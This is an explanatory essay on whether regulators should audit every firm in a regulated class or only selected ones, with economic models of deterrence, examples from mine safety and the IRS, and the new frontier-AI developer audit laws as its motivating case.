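# Auditing every firm in a regulated class or only selected ones: deterrence, burden and the case of frontier AI

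## What it means to audit a whole class

A regulatory audit is a check, backed by law, on whether a firm is following the rules that apply to it. Regulators seldom have the staff to check every firm closely or know which firms are breaking the rules, so they have to decide whom to audit. Some agencies audit every firm in the class they oversee, year after year, whatever its record. Others put the same staff hours into the firms they most suspect.

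Whether to audit every firm or only some is now a practical question for artificial intelligence because Illinois has enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), which requires yearly audits of every large developer of the most powerful models, beginning in January 2028. Federal bills would go further. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would add ongoing assessment of the very largest developers by government-licensed verifiers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026).

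### The class, and four ways of choosing within it

The regulated class is the set of firms that a rule covers. A firm may belong to a class because of its status, such as holding a bank licence or operating an underground mine, or because it crosses a threshold for assets, revenue or, for AI developers, the computing power used to train a model. Membership does not depend on conduct, so the class of licensed banks includes banks that have never broken a rule as well as those with a long history of fines.

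The word "audit" has many near-synonyms. Mine agencies speak of inspections and bank supervisors of examinations. *From chasing violations to managing risks* (Blanc, 2016), a doctoral thesis on how governments inspect businesses, adds "control", "surveillance" and "supervision". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an inspection broadly in its guide for inspectorates, as any visit or check by authorised officials, whether of products, premises, activities or documents (OECD, 2018). Some laws require firms to hire a private auditor to do the same work.

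There are four basic ways to choose whom to audit.

In a universal audit, or blanket audit, a regulator audits every member of a class, whatever its record. For example, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), a US federal agency, must inspect each underground mine four times a year and each surface mine twice, according to MSHA's *Mine Inspections*.

A regulator can conduct random audits, choosing which firms to examine at random. The Internal Revenue Service, the US federal tax agency, selects some of the returns it examines this way, mainly to estimate how much tax goes unpaid across the country. A sample of suspicious returns would make that estimate far too high.

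A targeted audit examines a firm or taxpayer that some signal marks as more likely to be breaking the rules. For example, the same tax agency uses a computer to score returns by how likely an examination is to change the tax due, and uses the scores to help pick which returns to examine.

Or it can wait for a complaint or an incident. MSHA sends inspectors when someone reports hazardous conditions at a mine.

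Real agencies mix these methods. MSHA, for example, makes fixed visits and responds to complaints, but it also inspects certain mines more often because they have high levels of explosive or toxic gas. The gas is a sign of danger rather than of violation, since a gassy mine may have a scrupulous operator. "Risk-based" enforcement, the phrase most governments now use, can mean selecting firms on either basis. The OECD defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its magnitude, and insists that a high risk is very different from a high likelihood of violation. A regulator that follows this definition will sometimes pass over a probable rule-breaker whose breaches do little harm and instead inspect a careful firm that handles something lethal.

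The OECD also wants most inspections to be proactive, with regulators using data on the danger of the activity, the scale of the operation, the people nearby and the firm's track record to choose which firms to inspect. It wants regulators to screen complaints for credibility and seriousness rather than answer every one with a visit. But it accepts that a minimum frequency of inspection can be necessary to keep supervision credible, and that an agency may sometimes need to visit a firm just to understand what the market is doing.

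### Covered, audited, caught

People who argue about auditing often conflate three separate facts about a firm: that a rule covers it, that someone audits it under that rule, and that the audit catches its violations. A rule can cover a firm for decades without anyone inspecting it, and an inspector who does come can miss a violation.

The audit probability is the chance that a given firm is audited in a given period, and the detection rate is the chance that an audit finds a violation that exists. A universal audit sets the audit probability at 100 percent but doesn't determine the detection rate, since an inspector can visit every site in a district and examine none of them closely. US mine law sets the audit probability for underground mines by requiring four visits a year. Separate provisions address the detection rate by requiring inspectors to cover each mine in its entirety and forbidding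 advance notice of the visit.

Because staff time is limited, auditing a larger share of firms usually lowers the chance that each audit finds an existing violation. In a hypothetical class of 1,000 firms, 100 are breaking a rule, and the regulator has 1,000 days of staff time, enough to spend one day on each firm. If a one-day audit finds an existing violation 30 percent of the time, the regulator catches 30 of the 100 violators and spends 900 days on firms that had done nothing wrong.

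Alternatively, the regulator can spend five days on each of 200 firms, and the longer audit might find 80 percent of violations. If the regulator picks the 200 at random, about 20 of them will be violators and it will catch 16. If it has a good signal of which firms are violating the rules, the 200 might include 60 violators, and it will catch 48. With a poor signal that puts only 30 violators among the 200, it will catch 24, fewer than the universal audit found. On these figures, targeting catches more violators than the universal audit only if the 200 firms include at least 38 of the 100 violators.

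The result is just as sensitive to the share of violations that a one-day audit finds. If that share is 60 percent, perhaps because the rule is simple and the evidence is easy to see, the universal audit catches 60 firms, more than selective auditing catches even with the good signal. The good signal is also less discriminating than it sounds, since 140 of the 200 firms it selects are compliant.

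Catching a violation is also a matter of degree. An MSHA inspector who finds one writes a citation that names the standard and rates the gravity of the breach by several factors, including the likelihood of injury. Two inspectors could rate the same loose cable differently. The OECD says that officials always exercise some discretion in deciding whether there is a violation and what it amounts to. A duty to audit every firm removes the regulator's discretion over whom to visit, but not the discretion officials have in judging what they find.

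### Deterrence and burden

The example above holds the number of violators fixed at 100. Most auditing aims to reduce that number, and it might do so in two ways.

Specific deterrence is the effect of an audit on the later conduct of the audited firm. A mine operator recently cited for bad ventilation may check the fans more often the next year. An audit can also make a firm less careful. An operator who knew the fans were faulty but received a clean report has learned that inspectors can miss faults. General deterrence is the effect that the prospect of an audit has on every firm that might face one. It can lead an operator to repair the fans before any inspector comes.

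Random audits make specific deterrence fairly easy to measure, because researchers can compare audited taxpayers in later years with similar taxpayers who were not selected. This comparison does not capture general deterrence, because both groups knew they might be audited. Both kinds of deterrence are harder to measure when every firm in a class is audited. With no unaudited members, researchers have to compare the class with firms just outside it or with its own conduct before the rule took effect, and those firms and years also differ in other ways.

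Audit results also don't settle how well audits deter. If inspectors visit every firm in a class and find almost nothing, the prospect of a visit may have kept the firms honest, or the inspectors may be missing a great deal. The OECD warns agencies against judging themselves by the number of inspections they make or violations they find, because an agency judged that way has an interest in low compliance. It recommends tracking outcomes such as deaths, injuries and pollution, with improvements in compliance as a proxy. But it concedes that changes in those outcomes are hard to trace to inspectors, and gives the example of food, whose safety depends mostly on the people who cook and eat it.

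Compliance burden is what a firm must do, give up or spend because of an audit, apart from any penalty. Staff have to find documents and answer questions. The firm may have to pause work or delay a product until the auditors finish. It may also have to show confidential material to outsiders, and where the law makes it hire the auditor, it pays the fee. Under a universal audit, every firm in the class bears this burden, however well it behaves. Targeting shifts the burden towards firms that the signal flags. Some of these will be compliant, like the 140 in the example, and they will face a heavier audit than if the regulator had divided its audit days evenly across the class.

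### Two opposed claims

Auditing every firm can catch violators that the regulator would not have suspected. The signals used to select firms for audit are only as good as the regulator's knowledge of how firms misbehave, so a firm that has found a new way to break the rules, or that keeps its record tidy, may never trigger one. If the regulator visits every firm in the class, none can count on being overlooked. This argument is strongest where a single missed violator can do irreversible damage. The OECD says that enforcement is relatively less necessary when someone can remedy the harm at reasonable cost. By the same reasoning, a wasted visit to a safe mine matters little compared with an explosion in an unsafe one.

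Supporters of universal audits also argue that they are fairer, because firms under the same rule get the same scrutiny and officials cannot favour or target a firm by choosing whom to visit. The OECD reports that lawyers in a number of countries read the legislation as requiring full enforcement of every norm, leaving officials no discretion. Blanc, who argues for risk-based inspection, holds that governments may legitimately organise inspections for the best results in safety and welfare, even if this means firms are not treated strictly equally. He adds that governments then need to structure and limit the discretion this gives inspectors.

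Critics of universal audits reply that such audits devote most of their effort to firms that were complying anyway. Britain made this view official policy after a review for the Treasury, Hampton's *Reducing administrative burdens* (2005). The National Audit Office (2008), the country's public spending watchdog, lists among the review's principles that "No inspection should take place without a reason" and that regulators should use risk assessment to concentrate their resources where the need is greatest. In May 2005 HM Treasury promised to extend the approach to customs and tax work "instead of blanket requirements". A later code of practice for regulators was based on the same review, and SHP's *Businesses and unions react to Regulators’ Compliance Code* quotes the responsible minister, Shriti Vadera, on the need to ease the load on businesses that operate within the rules. On this view,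 firms can earn fewer visits by complying, an incentive that a universal audit does not offer.

The critics also object that the audits become predictable. A firm that goes through the same audit every year learns what the auditors check, so it can put those things in order before they arrive and neglect the rest. US mine law partly addresses this by banning advance notice, so an operator who is certain of four visits still does not know the days. The ban does less to conceal what the inspectors will check, which an experienced operator can probably guess.

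The OECD goes further, claiming that effective universal coverage by inspections is impossible and that the evidence for this is overwhelming. Where the law requires universal coverage anyway, the OECD says, inspectors run out of time and end up choosing firms arbitrarily instead of by risk. This is persuasive for a food inspectorate responsible for tens of thousands of kitchens, but much less so for a small class of firms. Whether a regulator can inspect every firm thoroughly depends on how many firms there are, how long each inspection takes and how many inspectors it can pay. A government could presumably examine ten firms thoroughly every year if it wanted to.

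Official guidance also favours targeting more confidently than the research justifies. Blanc helped to prepare the OECD's guide, so his thesis is not independent of it, though the thesis is more cautious. It treats the claim that risk-based inspection brings better outcomes, lower costs or both as a hypothesis. Blanc thinks that existing data, especially comparisons between countries, lend the hypothesis some support, but he says that attributing outcomes to inspections is very problematic in many cases. He also says that the wider debate over whether there should be more inspections or fewer involves many preconceptions and little analysis.

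## How the chance of an audit changes the decision to comply

Economic models of auditing start with a single firm deciding whether to break a rule. Breaking it would bring a gain, such as the money saved by skipping a safety test, along with some chance of a penalty. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968, assumes that people offend when the expected utility of doing so exceeds what they could get by using their time and resources elsewhere. He writes the expected utility of an offence as

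EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction and U converts money into utility. A risk-neutral firm regards a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million as equally bad. For such a firm the expression reduces to Y − pf, so it offends when the gain exceeds the probability of punishment multiplied by its size.

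Where audits are the only way of catching violators, p is the product of the audit probability and the detection rate. Writing g for the gain, a for the audit probability, d for the detection rate and F for the penalty, a risk-neutral firm complies when

g < a × d × F

Auditing every firm raises the chance of an audit to 1, but it does not change the chance that an audit finds a violation or the size of the fine. A firm that is certain of a yearly audit can still profit from a violation if the auditors are likely to miss it or the fine is small.

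For a risk-neutral firm, doubling the audit probability has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker shows that if an offender likes risk, a higher probability deters more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment, and if the offender dislikes risk, it deters less. A company's attitude to risk is hard to determine. A large company with many shareholders may be close to risk-neutral, while a start-up that will fail without a breakthrough has a reason to take risks.

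Allingham and Sandmo (1972) applied the same reasoning to income tax. Their taxpayer chooses how much income to hide, which Sandmo's later review, *An Evasive Topic*, describes as a risk-averse person's choice under uncertainty. Hiding the first dollar pays if the chance of detection times the penalty rate on hidden income is below the tax rate. At a 30 percent tax rate and a 60 percent penalty rate, it pays whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Risk aversion then limits how much more the taxpayer hides.

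Becker argues that a government concerned only with deterrence could reduce offences almost at will by raising the probability of conviction close to 1 and setting the punishment above the gain from offending. Auditing every firm, with a high detection rate and a stiff fine, is roughly this policy. But catching offenders costs money, as do many punishments, so Becker looks for the policy that minimises the sum of three losses: the harm from offences less the offenders' gains, the cost of catching and convicting people, and the social cost of punishing them. Some offences usually remain under that policy because preventing them would cause a greater loss than the offences themselves.

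### One hundred firms and forty audits

Suppose a regulated class has 100 firms, only 20 of which could gain from a violation. The penalty is $10 million. The regulator can afford 40 full audits a year, and a full audit finds an existing violation 80 percent of the time. The firms are risk-neutral and know all these figures.

If the regulator draws the 40 firms by lot, each firm faces an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.8 × $10 million, or $3.2 million. The regulator could instead spread the same staff time over all 100 firms. If the detection rate of these lighter audits falls to 25 percent, the expected penalty is $2.5 million.

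Suppose the regulator also has a risk flag, based on a lasting feature of a firm's business, that marks 80 percent of the would-be violators and 10 percent of the other firms. It flags 16 of the 20 and 8 of the 80. The regulator audits all 24 flagged firms and uses its remaining 16 audits on a random selection of the 76 unflagged ones. The expected penalty for a violation is then $8 million for a flagged firm and about $1.7 million for an unflagged one. If firms cannot tell whether they are flagged, a would-be violator has an 80 percent chance of facing the higher figure, so its expected penalty is about $6.7 million.

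Fully auditing all 100 firms would make every firm's expected penalty $8 million, but would require 2.5 times the budget. The table shows how many of the 20 would-be violators comply under each rule, depending on how much each firm could gain by violating.

| Audit rule | Expected penalty | Comply at a $3m gain | At $5m | At $7m | At $9m | Audits of the 80 firms with nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
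| 40 full audits at random | $3.2m | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 100 light audits | $2.5m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 40 full audits, flags known to firms | $8m or $1.7m | 16 | 16 | 16 | 0 | about 23 |
| 40 full audits, flags secret | $6.7m | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | about 23 |
| 100 full audits | $8m | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Keeping the flags secret improves deterrence when the gain is $5 million, because the four would-be violators without a flag cannot safely assume that they lack one. When the gain is $7 million, secrecy weakens deterrence. The average of $6.7 million is too low to deter any firm, whereas the 16 flagged firms would have complied if they had known about their flags.

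No rule works at $9 million, and more auditors would not help because the audit probability cannot exceed 100 percent. The regulator would need a detection rate above 90 percent or a larger fine.

The last column understates how many audits go to compliant firms, because it leaves out would-be violators who decide to comply. With secret flags and a gain of $5 million, all 40 audits go to compliant firms. With 100 full audits, all 100 go to compliant firms at every gain up to $7 million.

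Whether light audits perform poorly again depends on how far detection falls. A light audit takes 40 percent of the effort of a full one. If detection fell in proportion, to 32 percent, light audits of every firm would deter as well as full audits of 40 firms chosen at random. If detection fell only to 60 percent, the expected penalty would be $6 million, enough to deter all 20 firms that would gain $5 million by not complying, without any risk flag.

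### When certainty is more than the regulator needs

If a firm gains $5 million from a violation, auditing all 100 firms makes the expected penalty $8 million, which is $3 million more than the gain. Auditing 63 firms at random would still keep the expected penalty just over $5 million, so the regulator would deter the same 20 firms with 37 fewer audits. It would need only 38 random audits if the gain were $3 million, and 88 if it were $7 million.

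*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) contains a more general form of this result. Townsend considers an investor and a firm whose income only the firm can see unless someone pays for an audit. In his main model, each report the firm might make either always leads to an audit or never does. The best contract of this kind resembles ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum without an audit in good years, and auditors check its income when it says it cannot pay.

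Townsend then makes audits random. In his example the firm's income is either high or low, and under the original contract a report of low income always leads to an audit. A firm that falsely reports low income loses everything when audited, so it is much worse off than if it had told the truth. The contract can therefore lower the audit probability a little below 1 without making the lie attractive, and firms that really do have low income save some of the cost of proving it. Townsend calls this a major criticism of the scheme in which audits are certain, even though that scheme takes up most of his paper.

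Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, study a government that redistributes income and must pay to check what a taxpayer earns. They find that in very general circumstances it should audit some reports at random and reward the taxpayers found to be truthful. A reward deters violations in the same way as a larger fine. If every firm that passes an audit receives a bonus B, a would-be violator risks losing the bonus as well as paying the fine, and the condition becomes g < a × d × (F + B). In the example, adding a $2 million bonus to 100 full audits would raise the right-hand side to $9.6 million and deter even the firms with $9 million to gain. The government would also have to pay $2 million to each of 100 companies for obeying the law, which may be why regulators rarely propose such bonuses.

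Becker's own analysis supports even rarer audits. If offenders are risk-neutral, the government can halve the probability of conviction, double the fine and leave the expected punishment unchanged while spending less on enforcement. Repeating this step leads to a probability close to zero and an enormous fine. In the example, one full audit a year with a penalty of $1 billion would give each firm the same expected penalty, $8 million, as 100 full audits with a penalty of $10 million.

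A firm cannot pay more than it owns, though, and many laws cap fines far below that. These limits are largely why audit probabilities have to be high. In the example, with a gain of $7 million, the regulator has to audit 88 firms because the penalty is limited to $10 million. If the penalty were $22 million, 40 random audits would be enough.

Large fines also give firms a stronger reason to hide what they are doing, so the detection rate falls as the fine rises. Dechenaux and Samuel (2016), in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*, credit this point to Malik (1990) and ask how it changes with the type of inspection. In their model, the fine should always be as large as possible when inspectors arrive by surprise, but a smaller fine may be better when they announce the visit. They contrast airport security, which inspects every traveller's baggage, with the New York subway,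 which searches passengers' bags at random. Air travellers know that their bags will be scanned, but a universal audit can be less predictable, as the unannounced visits to US mines show.

### Concentrating a small budget

Auditing all firms at the same rate can be a mistake when the budget is small, even if the regulator doesn't know which firms are more likely to violate the rules. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, show why with a tax example. Everyone can gain $100 by claiming a false deduction, and the penalty is $1,000. The tax agency has enough staff to audit 6 percent of taxpayers. If it audits them uniformly, the expected penalty is $60, so everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose surnames begin with A to M, at a rate of 12 percent, that half of the population faces an expected penalty of $120 and stops cheating,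 while the other half cheats just as it would have under uniform audits.

The same method works with the 100 firms. If a firm gains $5 million by violating the rules, 40 random audits deter none of the 20 would-be violators. Suppose the regulator instead picks 63 firms at random, tells them they are on a list, and draws its 40 audits from that list. Each listed firm then faces an expected penalty of about $5.1 million, and the regulator can expect to deter 12 or 13 of the 20. If the gain were $7 million, the regulator could list 45 firms and deter about nine.

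Lando and Shavell generalise this to people whose gains differ. Every offence has an enforcement probability at which each officer does the most good. If the budget is too small to apply that probability to everyone, the best policy is to apply it to as large a group as possible and not enforce against the rest. With a larger budget, everyone should face some enforcement, though two different rates may still work better than a single rate.

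Concentrated enforcement works only if people in the chosen group know they are in it and cannot easily leave. Drivers, for example, will switch to an unpatrolled road if it is just as convenient. Lando and Shavell also point out that the advantage of concentrating disappears if the agency can add staff at constant cost, because if high enforcement is worth paying for in one district, it is also worth paying for in an identical one. Their argument for leaving some people alone therefore applies to agencies that cannot expand, at least in the short run. Legislators who can vote for more inspectors could expand the agency instead.

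Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, applies a similar argument to whether a school should announce what a test will cover. He argues that this depends on how hard students find learning and how much monitoring costs. For students who find learning hard, the school should announce exactly what the test requires, even though educators worry that this leads students to learn only what is on it. If the test could cover anything, these students might decide that no topic is worth the effort.

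Auditors with one day per firm face much the same choice. They could sample the whole rulebook and find a quarter of violations, or announce that they will check the most dangerous third of it thoroughly. If they found 80 percent of the violations in that third, they would deter firms with $7 million to gain from breaking those rules, but almost no firms from breaking the rest. Critics of predictable audits fear this kind of neglect, but when the budget is small, checking only the most dangerous third may still be better than sampling the whole rulebook.

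### When the regulator makes choices too

The calculations so far assume that the regulator announces a policy and sticks to it. But once every firm complies, audits find no violations, and an agency with other work to do will be tempted to stop auditing. Firms that foresee this will start breaking the rules again.

Economists call this situation the inspection game. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015) starts from a version in which inspecting costs the regulator i and a conviction is worth y to it. The firm gains π from an undetected offence and loses γ, net of any gain, if it offends while the regulator is inspecting. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, because the other would exploit it. In equilibrium, the regulator inspects with probability π / (π + γ) and the firm offends with probability i / y.

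If a firm gains $5 million by offending and the fine is $10 million, it loses a net $5 million when caught, and the regulator inspects half the time. If a conviction is worth five times the cost of an inspection to the regulator, firms offend one time in five. If the fine rises to $20 million, the regulator inspects only a quarter of the time, and firms still offend one time in five. Violations don't fall because the regulator responds to the higher fine by inspecting less. When Dilmé and Garrett add a cost of moving staff in and out of inspection work, a permanent increase in the penalty leads to more offending in the long run, though they warn that this result is sensitive to the details of the model.

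A law that requires an audit of every firm prevents this kind of relaxation. The agency has to keep visiting even when it expects to find nothing, so firms cannot count on audits becoming less frequent. This is one of the better theoretical arguments for a universal duty, and it does not depend on auditing everyone being an efficient use of staff. But an auditor who expects every firm to be compliant may do the required audit badly, and would then be less likely to detect a violation even though the audit rate had not fallen.

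In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) modelled non-compliance as the result of taxpayers and an enforcement agency responding to one another. They criticised earlier work for looking only at the taxpayer's decision. Their earlier working paper, *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor* (1983), divides taxpayers into honest ones, who always report correctly, and strategic ones, who cheat when it pays. In this model, an increase in the share of strategic taxpayers makes each of them less likely to cheat, by exactly enough to leave total compliance unchanged.

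The auditor's incentives explain why the number of violators does not depend on the number of strategic firms. Suppose an agency finds auditing worthwhile only if at least 10 of 100 firms are violating. If 20 firms are strategic, half of them can violate before the agency responds, and if 40 are, a quarter can. Either way, the number of violators settles at 10, where the agency is indifferent between auditing and not auditing. If every firm must be audited, the agency no longer makes this choice, so the number of strategic firms matters again.

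Tax agencies also have information that the police lack because, as Reinganum and Wilde observe in *Sequential Equilibrium Detection and Reporting Policies in a Model of Tax Evasion*, taxpayers, unlike burglars, must file an account of their own behaviour. Returns let the agency distinguish between taxpayers before it audits anyone, so applying the same detection probability to all of them may be wasteful. In a more recent paper, *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study an authority that divides a good among people who all want as much as possible and that can audit only some of them. The authority's best policy combines random audits aimed at particular claims with deliberate distortions in how much people receive.

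### Using the past: violators and incidents

A firm's own record is a risk signal that the firm can change. Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted*, asked why many polluters comply even though inspections are rare and fines are small. In his model, the regulator inspects firms with good records lightly and firms with bad records heavily, and moves firms between the two groups according to what inspectors find. A firm in the heavily inspected group may comply even when the expected fine is below its gain from violating, because complying can return it to the lightly inspected group.

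The $9 million case illustrates this. Each year, the regulator audits a random quarter of the firms with clean records. If it catches a firm violating, it puts the firm on a watch list the following year and audits it every year until an audit finds no violation. A firm on the list gains $9 million by violating and faces an expected penalty of $8 million, so it would violate if it considered only that year. But it would then probably stay on the list, while a year of compliance would return it to the group audited at random, where violating nets an expected $7 million a year. A reasonably patient firm therefore complies whenever it is on the list.

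The firm complies for roughly one year in six, because the regulator catches a violator in the lenient group about once in five years. It violates the rest of the time. This is a modest achievement, but full audits of all 100 firms deter nobody at $9 million, and the watch list needs only about 28 audits a year.

The regulator could also wait until something goes wrong and then investigate. Mookherjee and Png analyzed the choice between the two methods in *Monitoring vis-à-vis investigation in enforcement of law* (1992). Investigation saves the cost of visiting firms where nothing has happened, but it works only if someone notices traces of the violation and a later penalty can still deter. A falsified emissions log may never cause an incident that exposes it, and the threat of a fine may not deter a firm from risking an explosion that would put it out of business anyway.

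Monitoring also covers many offences at once. Shavell's *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* distinguishes enforcement aimed at one type of harmful act from enforcement that can detect many types, such as a police patrol. When all enforcement is specific, extreme sanctions are best for all acts under a wide range of assumptions, but when it is general, sanctions should be low for acts that do little harm. A yearly audit of a firm's whole operation is general enforcement. The firm faces the same chance of an audit whether it has omitted a signature or disabled an alarm, so the penalties have to reflect the difference in harm.

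### When theory favours auditing everyone

The example shows roughly how much harm a violation must do before auditing every firm is worth the cost. When a violation gains a firm $7 million and firms know whether the regulator has flagged them, 40 audits leave four violators. Fully auditing all 100 firms would prevent those four violations but require 60 more audits. If each audit costs the regulator and the firm $500,000 together, the extra audits cost $30 million, or $7.5 million per violation prevented. Becker's accounting also counts the offender's lost $7 million gain as a cost of prevention, so auditing every firm is worthwhile only if a violation does more than $14.5 million of harm.

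Grave harm justifies auditing every firm only if the penalty is capped, by law or by what the firm can pay. Without a cap, a large enough fine would make random audits deter violations just as well. Grave harm and a capped penalty often occur together, because billions of dollars of damage from an accident can exceed the assets of the company that caused it.

A weak risk signal strengthens the case further. Suppose the flag marks only half of the 20 would-be violators and 30 percent of the other firms. The regulator then spends 34 of its 40 audits on flagged firms, 24 of which have nothing to gain from violating. If firms know whether they are flagged and the gain from violating is $5 million, the regulator deters 10 of the 20, compared with 16 under the better flag. If the flags are secret, the regulator deters none, because the average expected penalty falls to about $4.4 million, which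 is less than the gain.

On a fixed budget, a universal rule also compares well with selective auditing only if audits are cheap or the class is small. The regulator in the example could fully audit every firm in a class of 40. Risk signals also tend to be weak in a small class, because the regulator has seen too few violations to learn what precedes them.

### What the models leave out

Nearly all of these models treat violations as deliberate. Many violations are mistakes, and a firm that does not know it is breaking a rule is not weighing a gain against the fine. Such a firm can still learn from an audit what it is doing wrong. A universal audit gives more firms this benefit, which the deterrence condition does not include.

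Auditors can also penalise compliant firms by mistake. Scotchmer and Slemrod (1988) note that an auditor's assessment of taxable income is partly random, because the tax code is vague in its details and auditors differ in their judgment. If an audited firm that complied is wrongly fined with probability e, complying no longer removes the threat of a fine, and the condition for compliance becomes g < a × (d − e) × F. Under 100 full audits, an error rate of 10 percent would cut the expected cost of violating rather than complying from $8 million to $7 million. About eight of the 80 firms that had no reason to violate would also be fined, compared with about three under 40 random audits.

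Real firms also have to estimate the audit probability and the detection rate, and they seem to learn partly from what happens to other firms. Dilmé and Garrett cite a finding by Shimshack and Ward (2005) that a fine against one paper mill for water pollution reduced violations at other firms in the same state the following year. Under a universal rule, a firm can read the audit probability in the statute, which is an advantage if firms would otherwise underestimate it. But the firm also learns from each yearly visit what auditors miss, which may be one reason why knowing an audit will happen does not always raise compliance.

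Norms are harder to include in these models. When the chance of detection is low, the Allingham and Sandmo condition implies that almost everyone with an opportunity to hide income should hide at least a little, yet many people hide none. *The Tax Compliance Game* and its companion paper assume that some taxpayers are simply honest, while *An Evasive Topic* considers other accounts of taxpayers' preferences that might explain why some people don't evade at all. In most of these models the share of honest people is fixed, but a universal audit might raise or lower it. Honest firms may find it easier to stay honest if they know that auditors also check their competitors, or they may come to treat anything that passes the audit as permitted.

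## What firms and taxpayers do when an audit is certain

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to run a nearly universal audit of the largest US companies, first called the Coordinated Examination Program and later the Coordinated Industry Case program. The IRS began the program in 1966 and replaced it in 2019, according to *Corporate Taxpayer Responses to Size-Based Enforcement and Disclosure Thresholds* (DeBacker, Towery and Adhikari, 2025). Companies in the program expected an audit every year, so their tax returns are the closest evidence there is of what large firms do when an audit is certain.

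### Twelve points and a resident team

The IRS chose companies for the program mainly by size and complexity. A manual from the 2000s told IRS managers to score each company on seven measures: gross assets, gross receipts, number of major operating entities, number of industries, foreign assets, transactions with related companies, and foreign tax. A company with 12 points qualified. For example, a company with $3 billion in assets (4 points), $2.5 billion in receipts (3), four major operating entities (3) and operations in two industries (2) would qualify without any points for what it owned or earned abroad. The score did not take into account whether the company had underpaid its tax before.

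With approval from their superiors, managers could leave out a company that had enough points, or include one that had too few but was complex enough to need a full team. Team managers also decided which tax years to examine. The rule was therefore looser than the fixed inspection schedule in US mine law.

*Taxpayer Behavior Under Audit Certainty* (Ayers, Towery and Seidman, 2015) describes the teams that audited companies in the program. They included field agents, industry specialists and experts in subjects such as engineering and excise tax, and they spent much of the year at the company's main place of business. Although the company was certain to be audited, the teams did not check everything, so the chance of an audit was lower for any single transaction.

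### What companies did when they entered

Companies do not have to disclose whether they are in the IRS program that audits companies every year. Earlier researchers had guessed, often by assuming that every company with more than $250 million in assets was in it. Ayers and colleagues used confidential IRS data and found that only 19.5 percent of those companies were.

The researchers first compared all program companies with other companies between 2000 and 2011. The program companies did not report higher tax rates, whether the rate was based on the federal tax on the original return or the cash taxes in the company's accounts. This comparison could mislead because the program companies were larger and more complex and may have had more ways to avoid tax.

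The researchers therefore matched 405 companies that entered the program for the first time in those years with two groups of similar companies, one that stayed outside the program and one that had already been in it for at least four years. After entry, the new entrants' tax rates were statistically indistinguishable from those of both groups. If the certainty of an audit deterred tax avoidance, the new entrants should have begun to pay more than the companies outside.

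The new entrants did change their accounts. Relative to both comparison groups, they increased their reserves for tax they might have to pay if the authorities rejected a position on their returns, although nothing suggested that the returns had become more aggressive. US accounting rules already require companies to assume that the authorities will examine every uncertain position, so entering the program should not have changed the reserves. Ayers and colleagues suggest that the companies may have ignored this rule before they entered, or that the audits may have taught them that they would lose more disputes than they had thought. Either way, managers came to expect larger tax bills later but still filed the same kind of return.

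Companies outside the program could still be audited through the IRS's usual selection process for large corporations, and the agency's *Case Classification* describes the examination procedures for the two groups as very similar. The study therefore compares certain audits with selective ones. This is the right comparison for choosing between universal and targeted audits, but it cannot show what would happen if the IRS stopped auditing large companies altogether. A study of 405 companies could also miss a small effect.

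More auditing does seem to matter when audits are less common. Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman (2012) found that doubling the audit rate raised companies' effective tax rates by 7 percent, according to *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, a preliminary working paper by Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025). Hoopes and colleagues also surveyed corporate tax executives, many of whom said they took note of past audit rates.

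It is less clear whether the annual audits recovered more tax than selective ones would have. In a 2015 summary, Ayers and colleagues reported larger settlements for companies in the program and concluded that it raised revenue mainly by disallowing tax positions. The abstract of the published article, *Tax Reporting Behavior Under Audit Certainty* (Ayers, Seidman and Towery, 2019), does not mention settlements and concludes that the program appeared to have no greater deterrence or enforcement effects than the standard process.

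The two statements may be compatible, since large and complex companies would probably have large settlements under any method of selection. Cash taxes can include settlements for earlier years, so a big gain from the annual audits should eventually have raised cash tax rates, but those rates did not rise. The published conclusion deserves more weight for now, though the disagreement over settlements is unresolved.

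### Why certainty might not deter

Mills and Sansing (2000), whose argument Ayers and colleagues summarise, suggested that the certainty of an audit could even encourage tax avoidance. A large company reports one income to its shareholders and another to the IRS, and a wide gap between them may attract an audit. A company that hopes to escape an audit therefore has a reason to keep the gap small, but that reason no longer applies if the IRS will audit it anyway.

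Suppose a company's tax return already includes some doubtful positions that would cost it an expected $10 million if the IRS audited it. The company is considering a new position that would save $3.5 million in tax but cost an expected $3 million in an audit. Under selective auditing, the chance of an audit is 40 percent without the new position and 60 percent with it. Adding the position raises the company's expected loss from $4 million to $7.8 million. This $3.8 million increase is more than the tax it would save, so the company leaves the position out.

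When an audit is certain, adding the new tax position raises the company's expected loss by only $3 million, from $10 million to $13 million, so the company adds it. Selective auditing deterred the company because the new position would have drawn auditors' attention to the old ones.

The result reverses if the company has nothing else to hide. The expected cost of the new position would then be $1.8 million under selective auditing and $3 million under a certain audit, so the certain audit would deter the company more. Some companies in the program may have become more careful and others less careful, which could leave the average unchanged.

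An experiment in Minnesota points to a second explanation. In 1995, 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers received a letter telling them that the returns they were about to file would be "closely examined". Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (2001), compared them with taxpayers who received no letter. The results differed by income:

- Low- and middle-income recipients increased their tax payments relative to the control group. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade, such as those with self-employment or farm income. Among people with neither of these who also paid no estimated tax, it was not statistically significant.
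- High-income recipients reported sharply less tax than the control group.

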